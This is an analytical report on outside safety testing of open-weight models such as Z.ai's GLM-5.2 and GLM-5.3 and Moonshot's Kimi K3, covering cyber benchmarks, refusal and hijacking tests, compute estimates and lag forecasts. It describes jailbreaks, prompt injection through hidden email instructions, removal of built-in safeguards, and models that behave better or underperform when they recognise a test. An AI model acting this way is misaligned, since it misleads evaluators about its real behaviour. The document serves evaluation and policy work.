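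The objection to this approach is that it overstates what reviewers know. An F in risk assessment means that serious harms are uncontrolled, but reviewers can't show that just by finding no evidence that a lab controls them. A customer who takes the grade literally might reject a careful lab that publishes nothing and choose a careless one that publishes a little. A lab could also raise its grade by releasing old test results, without making its model any safer.

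A buyer may have good reason to treat silence as failure, even though the objection is right about what the grades can tell us. A hospital that doesn't want to take the risk can refuse to buy from a lab that won't say whether it tested its model, without believing that the lab did no tests. But a government estimating how many labs test for biological dangers would get too low a number if it counted every silent lab as a "no".

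An index could show how many of a company's low marks come from evidence and how many come from missing information. On outside testing, Z.ai would then be marked "no", and DeepSeek and Mistral "unknown". All three currently have an F for risk assessment.

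## What outsiders learn by testing released models

Once a lab releases a model, outsiders can test it whether or not the lab answers their surveys. For example, several outside groups tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in areas where Z.ai had published no results. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, while SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, reportedly used Z.ai's public interface. Both found that GLM-5.2 would do offensive cyber work without refusing, but CAISI also found requests that it usually refused.

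### How good GLM-5.2 is at cyberattacks

CAISI ran capability tests, which measure how well a model does a task, and safeguard tests, which measure whether it refuses. Its main test of cyber capability was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can and earns points for up to 16 results, from crashing the program to taking control of it. CAISI also used CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult security puzzles, and several tests of software engineering, science and mathematics.

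| Benchmark (higher is better) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | No result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
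| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on science questions but scored little more than half as much on building attacks. An assessor who looked only at the science scores would think the two models were about equal. All five models score at least 90% on the science test, so it hardly distinguishes between them.

Developers may also have trained on public test questions, by accident or on purpose. CAISI wrote its own software test, PortBench, and keeps it private, so developers can't have trained on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, an older model. Auditors reading only Z.ai's documents would have seen the company's claim but couldn't have checked it.

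ExploitBench gives partial credit, so a score of about 21% doesn't show whether a model can complete an attack. A model could get that score by achieving three or four of the 16 results for every flaw, without ever completing an attack. A far more dangerous model could get the same score by completing an attack on nine of the 41 flaws and achieving nothing on the rest.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that GLM-5.2 is closer to the first. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the AI security company Irregular reports that the model solved none of the challenges in a set that required long chains of steps, although it often got through the early steps. It also solved none in a more open-ended set. Irregular placed the model's overall cyber capability in a similar range to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which CAISI also named as GLM-5.2's nearest match.

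Scores that give partial credit can be misleading, because a model can evidently earn many points without producing a complete attack. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai measured Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32.2% on ExploitBench. But when the American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, it didn't reach the most severe result, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20 tasks. The two tests of Kimi K3 may have used different settings.

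CAISI combines its scores into one number per model with item response theory, a method from exam marking. Each model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model succeeds is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then scales the scores so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. The method lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests. On CAISI's combined cyber scale, GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.6. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind comparable closed models.

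However, the formula treats cyber skill as one quantity, which hides differences that matter for safety. A model that finds flaws well but can't exploit them could get the same θ as a model with the opposite strengths.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses to do

CAISI sent 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose to GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of them. It also refused most when CAISI added a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. CAISI had tried 30 jailbreaks on each model and picked the most effective, but with GLM-5.2 even that one tended to make the answers less detailed.

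GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when CAISI gave it tasks instead of questions. It never refused to help build an attack in ten ExploitBench tasks, each allowing up to 300 messages. None of these tasks used openly malicious wording. The model's refusals therefore seem to depend more on the purpose a user states than on the work itself, so they give little protection against a user who doesn't reveal a harmful purpose.

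Ten tasks are a small sample. If they were a random selection of such work, a model that refused 26% of the time would still have a 5% chance of refusing none of the ten. All ten tasks also involve the same piece of software, so GLM-5.2 might behave differently if someone asked it to attack, say, a power company's control system.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models tested. Those included DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, so the weakest safeguards in the comparison also came from smaller labs.

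CAISI scored whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A model that gave long, wrong instructions would look less safe on this test than one that gave a short, correct hint. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.2's biological safeguards are weaker than those on the American models, but it doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

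The result also doesn't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully. For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with any filters their developers had added. It ran GLM-5.2 without extra filters, because someone who downloads the weights doesn't get any. This comparison is right for judging what a user can obtain. But some of the American models' advantage may come from the filters, and without them Anthropic's or OpenAI's models might have answered more of the questions.

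An attacker can try to hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as an email. CAISI tested this in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. It chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, with five runs. The first test was broader but used attacks that were already public, and Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 to resist them.

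Even so, this was one of GLM-5.2's best results, and Z.ai had published nothing on the subject. An assessor who took the lack of published results as a sign of failure would have been wrong about hijacking but closer to right about biology.

### What SaferAI found

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber work or dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2's capabilities were only a few months behind those of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on cyber and biological tasks.

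The comparison with Opus 4.7 is hard to interpret. If the model wouldn't complete the cyber benchmark, SaferAI couldn't use it to measure the model's full capabilities. The estimate of a few months must then rely partly on other evidence, such as GPT-5.5's results or scores that someone else obtained.

The Next Web also doesn't report how many tasks SaferAI used. Finding no refusals in 100 varied tasks would suggest a true refusal rate below about 3%, but after finding none in ten, as with CAISI's exploit tasks, the rate could still be as high as 26%.

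CAISI and SaferAI agree on the most important points. Both found that GLM-5.2 will carry out offensive cyber tasks, that its biological safeguards are weaker than those of leading American models, and that its capabilities are months rather than years behind. They tested the model separately and probably with different software, so a mistake by one group is unlikely to explain the shared results.

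Some people would not count zero refusals as a fault. Defenders also need to find flaws and see whether an attack works, and a model that refuses to help with this is of little use to them. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told reporters that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more.

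Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than the organisations they attack. A ransomware group, unlike a hospital, can change its methods in a week. GLM-5.2's willingness to help may benefit a well-staffed technology company while making a hospital with two IT workers less safe. Refusal rates alone can't show which effect is larger.

### Why the two tests differ

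CAISI and SaferAI disagree most clearly about refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests and answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models. SaferAI reported no refusals in either field.

Task framing is the most likely explanation, and CAISI's results support it. The same copy of GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a bad purpose but none of the ten tasks that didn't. If SaferAI wrote its tasks as ordinary technical work, we would expect zero refusals in cyber based on CAISI's results. The explanation is less certain for biology because CAISI tested only questions, not longer tasks, in that area.

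For other models, test results can depend heavily on the access route. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes an experiment in which AI agents judged whether to accept biological tasks. In one set-up with GPT-5.5, 60% of routine tasks ended in refusal, but two-thirds of those refusals came from a filter on the provider's service, not from the model's own reasoning. A tester who recorded only the final refusals would have attributed three times as many to the model as it made.

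But filters are a poor explanation for the difference between CAISI's and SaferAI's refusal rates. Filters on Z.ai's public interface should have caused more refusals for SaferAI than CAISI got from the bare weights, but SaferAI got fewer. Z.ai's service could still have made the model more willing to help, for instance by adding hidden instructions to each conversation. A simpler explanation is that SaferAI's tasks didn't trigger Z.ai's filters, if it had any.

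Software settings can also change results. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its own users. To check that its set-up worked, CAISI reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published, one in science and one in mathematics. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, so a tester who didn't know about the prompt would have underrated the model.

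Comparing Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 with CAISI's gives an idea of how large such effects are in cyber tests. Z.ai's score was 24.4%, according to DeepLearning.AI's article, three points above CAISI's. CAISI gives its score a margin of 0.9 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, but different settings easily could. The difference is still much smaller than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models.

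Testers could tell these explanations apart by giving the same prompts to the downloaded model and to Z.ai's service on the same day. They could still repeat the downloaded model's results years later, but the service's results might change within a week because Z.ai can alter its filters or instructions at any time.

### Comparing several labs at once

Tests of a single model can't show whether its weaknesses are unusual. CAISI ran models from Z.ai and DeepSeek through the same software and safeguard tests, so their results can be compared. The two were almost equal at software engineering, but Z.ai's model was more careful with sensitive biology. The Future of Life Institute's index, which draws on benchmarks and documents, also ranked Z.ai above DeepSeek, consistent with CAISI's results.

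Researchers in China also run such comparisons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, examines cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, and strategic deception, among other dangers. The laboratory's wider programme also covers self-replication and collusion between models. For each danger, the researchers propose a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that models should not cross.

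This work is valuable for assessing Chinese labs because it covers subjects that the tests required by Chinese law mostly leave out. A testing laboratory that gives every developer's models the same tasks can fill part of that gap without the developers' help.

A red or yellow line is easy for policymakers to use, but it leaves out detail. A model just below a line gets the same label as one far below it, although the next release from the first model's developer might well cross the line. An assessor should therefore look for the underlying scores as well as the label.

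Government testers have concentrated on the most capable open-weight models, such as those from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. This makes sense if the aim is to find the greatest dangers, but buyers have less help when they choose a weaker model from a little-known lab.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. On August 14, 2026, it announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Customers could already use the model through Z.ai's service, and Z.ai arranged for security partners it had vetted to evaluate the model before the weights came out.

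This time Z.ai published cyber scores at launch. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find software flaws. That was slightly above Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly twice the 43.2% that Z.ai had reported for GLM-5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Z.ai benefits from impressive scores because they may lead security companies to buy access. But its ExploitBench figure for GLM-5.2 was only a little above CAISI's, so its figure for GLM-5.3 is probably in the right range. Both scores measure capability, so they don't show how often GLM-5.3 refuses a dangerous request or what the security partners found.

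The timing is too weak to show that outside testers caused this change, although CAISI had published its assessment of GLM-5.2 only four weeks earlier. Z.ai attributed the change to the model's own ability, and the model's scores support that. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, which made cyber risks harder for any lab to ignore. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills, but he did so on August 17, after Z.ai had announced the delay.

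Two weeks is also a short time for such tests. CAISI finished its work 22 days after GLM-5.2 was released, although Z.ai knows its own models better and could have started testing before the announcement. Z.ai designed its restriction on GLM-5.3 to be temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have placed lasting restrictions on their most capable cyber models and require organisations to register before using them.

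Z.ai didn't delay every version, either. Around the same time, it released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model that people had been using under the name Ox Alpha. DeepLearning.AI's article gives no cyber scores for Flash and mentions no safety tests of it. Flash may be much weaker at cyberattacks, which would mean there was less reason to wait, but an assessor would need its scores to know.

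GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly a test can go out of date. Z.ai built it by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing the architecture, and its ExploitBench score more than doubled in Z.ai's own tests. Anyone who used CAISI's July report in late August to judge Z.ai's best model would have seriously underestimated it. The further training could also have made the model more or less likely to refuse requests, so CAISI's safeguard results don't carry over to GLM-5.3.

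DeepLearning.AI's article suggests that the model became better at building attacks than Z.ai had intended. Z.ai deliberately trained it to find flaws, and its skill at exploiting them grew as well. If that is right, a lab can't judge how dangerous its model is from the skills it meant to teach, and has to test each new version even when the changes look modest.

### When a model recognises a test

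Every result so far assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would with a real user. As Bengio and colleagues warned, some models can tell when they are being tested. The signs may include familiar questions, unusually tidy files, or a company that plainly doesn't exist. Training can unintentionally lead a model to behave better when it detects such signs.

Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request that it recognises as a test, and refuses the others at its normal rate, u. If it recognises a share r of the test questions, the tester measures a refusal rate of r + (1 − r)u. A measured rate of 80% would mean a normal rate of 60% if the model recognised half the questions, but if it recognised 80% of them, it might never refuse a real user. The tester can't tell from the measured rate alone which is true.

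A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so good safeguard results are less reliable than bad ones. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but those are the requests a model could most easily recognise as a test. Its failure to refuse the exploit tasks can't be good behaviour put on for a test. The hijacking results were good, so they deserve a little more doubt than the biology results.

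A model that recognised a test of dangerous skills might perform below its ability, leading testers to think it safer than it is. Nothing in CAISI's assessment suggests that GLM-5.2 did this. CAISI's checks against Z.ai's published scores don't rule it out, though, because they used harmless science and mathematics questions, on which a model would have no reason to underperform.

Outsiders can do more to check whether a model behaves differently in tests when its weights are open. They can rewrite a task until it looks like ordinary work, run it thousands of times without the developer noticing, and study the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised the test. But only the company running a service has records of how the model behaves with real customers. Outsiders can't compare Z.ai's records with the model's behaviour in tests unless Z.ai shares them.

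### What testers can't do without the lab

The most serious limit of testing open-weight models after release is that the results come too late to inform the decision to release the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI completed its assessment on July 8 and published the findings on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). Anyone could download the model during that month. The assessment could still help a hospital decide whether to use GLM-5.2, or help defenders prepare for attackers who use it.

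A lab can solve this problem by giving testers the model early. Governments could also ask for early access, but the White House's voluntary review of cyber risks covers certain closed frontier models and has reportedly left out open-weight ones so far. This is odd because a developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after a bad result, but can't recall open weights once people have downloaded them.

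**Removing safeguards.** Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is also of limited use once people can alter the model. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers working with the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained refusals in place, and warns that its results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

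Closed models have weak safeguards too. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. xAI and Google can fix the faults for all their customers at once. Z.ai can fix its own service, but it can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded.

For an open-weight model, capability is therefore a better guide than refusals to what a determined attacker could do. GLM-5.2 never refused the exploit tasks, so removing its safeguards would probably not raise its ExploitBench score much. In biology, CAISI measured how often the model refused and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were accurate, which is the most important question about deliberate misuse.

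Refusals still matter for people who use the model without modifying it, including a teenager who asks a dangerous question out of curiosity. Resistance to hijacking protects the person running the agent, who has no reason to remove it.

Anyone may download GLM-5.2, but few people can afford the hardware to run it properly. It has the same architecture as GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, so the compressed version takes up about 750 gigabytes. That is more than five Nvidia H200 chips can hold, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. Testers can rent chips, as CAISI did, or pay for a hosted copy whose settings they don't control. A small non-profit may have to use a hosted copy and be less certain about what it has tested.

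Models behind a paid interface are harder to test without the developer's help, as SaferAI found with Opus 4.7. CAISI avoided this problem when testing Opus 4.8 because it had a version without outer filters. The lab Writer keeps its main model closed, so an independent tester with an ordinary account would face the same difficulty as SaferAI.

Tests of a released model also can't show how well a lab protects its next one, or how it uses models inside the company. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 could keep others from getting the weights early only if the servers that held them were secure. A tester can measure whether GLM-5.3 resists hijacking in a simulated office, but that test doesn't show which of Z.ai's own systems the model's agents can change, or whether anyone checks their work.

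## Estimating training compute and forecasting capability from outside

Outsiders can test a model only once they have access to it, and for an open-weight model their results usually come too late to affect the release. They can get earlier warning by estimating how much compute a lab has used for training, or by measuring how far its models trail the frontier and forecasting when they will reach a given level of capability. Both methods work without the lab's help, but compute estimates are much more accurate if the lab has published a few basic figures.

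### Two formulas for training compute

If a lab has described its model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that the model learns from, and active parameters are the ones it uses to process each token. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which becomes significant when the texts are very long.

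If the lab has described its hardware instead, the estimate is:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data.

DeepSeek published enough about V3, its model from December 2024, for an outsider to use both formulas. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it sends each token through a small part of the network. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives:

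6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek also reported that this stage took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. An H800 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed. The estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations therefore implies a utilisation of about 35%.

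Calculating utilisation is a useful but limited check on DeepSeek's honesty. A utilisation above 100% would have been impossible, and 5% would have suggested that DeepSeek had made the model larger or trained it for longer than it said. A figure of 35% means that the token count and the chip-hours are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that both are true.

An outsider can easily miscalculate even with good figures. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 18 times too many and would wrongly put V3 above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The chip formula is also easy to misapply. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the H800's peak speed is about twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilisation was only about 17%, so an outsider who combined the 8-bit speed with 35% utilisation would get double the true figure.

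The estimate also leaves out some of DeepSeek's work. Training V3 to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and later training to make it useful and align its answers with human preferences took 5,000. Including both raises the total only to 3.4 × 10²⁴ if utilisation stayed the same. But DeepSeek also excluded its earlier research and trial runs, which outsiders have no good way to estimate.

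### What happens when a lab leaves figures out

For many newer models, outsiders have only some of the numbers needed to estimate training compute. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* gives the total size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as 2.8 trillion parameters. With only that figure, an assessor would have to guess how many parameters are active and how many tokens Moonshot trained the model on. The table shows four combinations of these guesses. The higher guess for active parameters assumes the same share as in DeepSeek-V3, and the other guesses are invented.

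| Active parameters | 15 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 56 billion (2% of the total) | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 154 billion (5.5% of the total) | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |

The highest estimate is more than seven times the lowest. Three of the four are above the European threshold, and all are well below the American one of 10²⁶. Unless the guesses are badly wrong, an assessor could be fairly confident that Kimi K3's initial training did not reach the American threshold, but couldn't say whether it reached the European one. Reporting the range shows this uncertainty, which a single number in the middle would hide.

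The chip formula helps little if a lab hides its chips, and some labs may have a reason to hide them. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. Moonshot has not responded, according to Business Standard. If the allegation is true, Moonshot could not fully disclose its hardware without admitting that it used those chips. Even a published chip count can mislead, because a cluster like Z.ai's may mostly serve customers rather than train models.

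Reinforcement learning can make both formulas inaccurate. In this later stage of training, the model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to favour whatever earned a good score. Writing an answer takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six more. If the developer discards most of the answers, the first formula underestimates compute because it leaves out the operations used to write them. The second formula can overestimate compute if an assessor assumes 35% utilisation for the whole stage, because chips usually run well below their training speed when a model writes one token at a time.

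The compute used in this later stage of training varies widely. V3's later training used 5,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek spent $294,000 turning V3 into R1, which would buy 147,000 chip-hours at the $2 an hour it assumed for V3. That is about 29 times as many, but only about 5% of V3's total.

GLM-5.3 shows why the omission matters for safety. Z.ai writes on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that every improvement over GLM-5.2 came from training after the initial run. An estimate of initial training compute would therefore be the same for both models, although GLM-5.3 is far better at building cyberattacks. An assessor who watched only for a big new training run would have had no warning of this change. Z.ai adds that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

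Even an exact figure for training compute would only roughly indicate what a model can do, because some labs use compute much more efficiently than others. The figure is more useful for working out which laws apply to a lab and whether its claims about costs are plausible.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between a frontier model reaching a certain level and another developer's model reaching it is a more direct measure of capability. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States both estimated this lag in July 2026 by running open and closed models through the same tests and looking for the closest match.

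AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to eight that need more than ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier.

The other was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with the older Opus 4.5. That makes the lag just under seven months.

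CAISI compared models on 15 benchmarks covering software, science, mathematics and cyber skills. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier. On the cyber tests, it matched Opus 4.6.

| Test | Open model | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| British short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | About 4 months |
| British short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | About 5 months |
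| British network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| British network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| American tests, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| American cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |

The two institutes agree closely on short cyber tasks, which is reassuring because they mostly used different tests. The longer lags come from measuring other abilities, such as carrying out simulated network attacks, which require a model to follow a plan over many steps. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled in these simulations because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of its plan. AISI also has fewer simulations than short tasks, so it gives their results less weight.

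AISI summarises its findings as a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. This range may understate the lag of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The model did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its day, so its lag there could be well over seven months. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, also places V4-Pro lower on the short tasks, between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. If the model is closer to GPT-5, its lag on those tasks is nearer eight months than five.

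### Why a lag is less exact than it looks

When models are matched by hand, a tiny difference in scores can halve the estimated lag, because frontier models come out only every month or two. If GLM-5.2 is exactly as good as Opus 4.6, its cyber lag is four months. If it is very slightly better, the first closed model to reach its level may have been one from April, and the lag drops to about two months.

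A trend line avoids this. CAISI puts models on a single scale of capability and fits a straight line through the scores of successive American frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1. If the line is a + bt, where t is time in months, a model released at time t with a score of θ has a lag of:

t − (θ − a) / b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier line starts at zero and rises 40 points a month. A model released in month 20 with a score of 640 matches the frontier of month 16, so it lags by four months. A 60-point error in its score would change that lag by a month and a half either way. Uncertainty about the line's slope and starting point widens the range further.

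Test settings can also change scores. In a joint British and American assessment later in July, GLM-5.2 scored about three points higher on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on Chrome, than it had in CAISI's own assessment.

Money makes a bigger difference. AISI limited each attempt at The Last Ones to 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could run V4-Pro about 71 times. If each run had a 5% chance of success and the runs were independent, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. Repetition wouldn't help if V4-Pro got stuck at the same step every time, but if success depends partly on luck, the lag for an attacker on a budget is shorter than the table suggests.

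AISI also thinks its method slightly underrates open models, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance. A criminal group that specialised in one model might get better results from it.

### Did open models catch up with Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model should have matched its cyber results between early August and early November. The 2025 lag of six to ten months would have put the match between October 2026 and February 2027, so a match before October would also suggest that the gap had narrowed.

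AISI did not make this forecast itself. It based its results on comparisons with models released up to February, and it warned that the results could not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

One of those jumps was on The Last Ones. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog's summary of the British tests, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. Kimi K3 was the first open model to do so, according to the results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

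| Model | Released | Attempts that finished | Average steps completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Kimi K3 reached the milestone of finishing the attack at least once on July 16, only 3.3 months after Mythos Preview and three weeks before the forecast window opened. The gap would be 3.6 months if measured to July 27, the date by which Moonshot planned to post the weights. But on the average number of steps, Kimi K3 had barely passed Opus 4.6 and had not caught up with Mythos Preview.

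The average is probably a better guide than the count of finished attacks. The two models succeeded four times in twenty attempts between them, and two equally good models would produce a lead at least as large as Mythos Preview's about 29% of the time by chance, so the count is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better. Kimi K3's single success still matters to anyone with a weakly defended network, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. However, the simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

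Mythos Preview was also unusually good at building complete attacks on software flaws, while Kimi K3 never completed one on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* judged that Kimi K3's overall results fitted the British estimate of four to seven months. That is fair for the average steps but does not show how early Kimi K3 finished a whole attack.

GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), against 56 of 410 (14%) for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance. Z.ai put the model on its own service on August 14, 4.2 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and released the weights two weeks later. Both dates fall early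 in the window.

Anthropic has a reason to describe GLM-5.3 as dangerous, because it competes with Z.ai and, Business Standard reports, has asked the US government to consider restricting some open models. But admitting that a rival has matched its own model is not obviously good for Anthropic's business, and other evidence supports its description. Z.ai measured an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 within three points of the score CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems in cyber capability by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

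The forecast was therefore right about building attacks. Its date for a model finishing the simulated network attack once was about three weeks too late, and Kimi K3's results did not show an open model finishing it as reliably as Mythos Preview. One good forecast is weak evidence that the method is reliable, especially since a three-month window is easy to hit. But the result counts against the older lag, which would have given a date at least six weeks too late for GLM-5.3.

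Matching frontier models may take longer on longer attacks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes this as part of a progression that Irregular had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 has only reached the start of that progression, its lag on these scenarios is about eight months, and if it is further along, the lag is shorter. Frontier models have since improved. The Straits Times reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test by Irregular, although some of these differed from the ones given to GLM-5.3.

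### Whose lag is it?

Evaluators mostly choose to test the best open models. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when it came out. The lag therefore describes whichever lab is ahead at the time, which was Z.ai in June, Moonshot in July, and Z.ai again in August. It was reasonable to forecast that some open model would reach this level by November, but much riskier to forecast that Moonshot would. The lag gives almost no information about StepFun or Mistral.

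The comparison between open and closed models gives even less information about a lab that has released nothing. Such a lab might be years behind the frontier or level with it, and no evaluator can place it on the chart. Developers also finish closed models some time before announcing them, so the lag measured from when a capability first existed is longer than the lag measured from its announcement.

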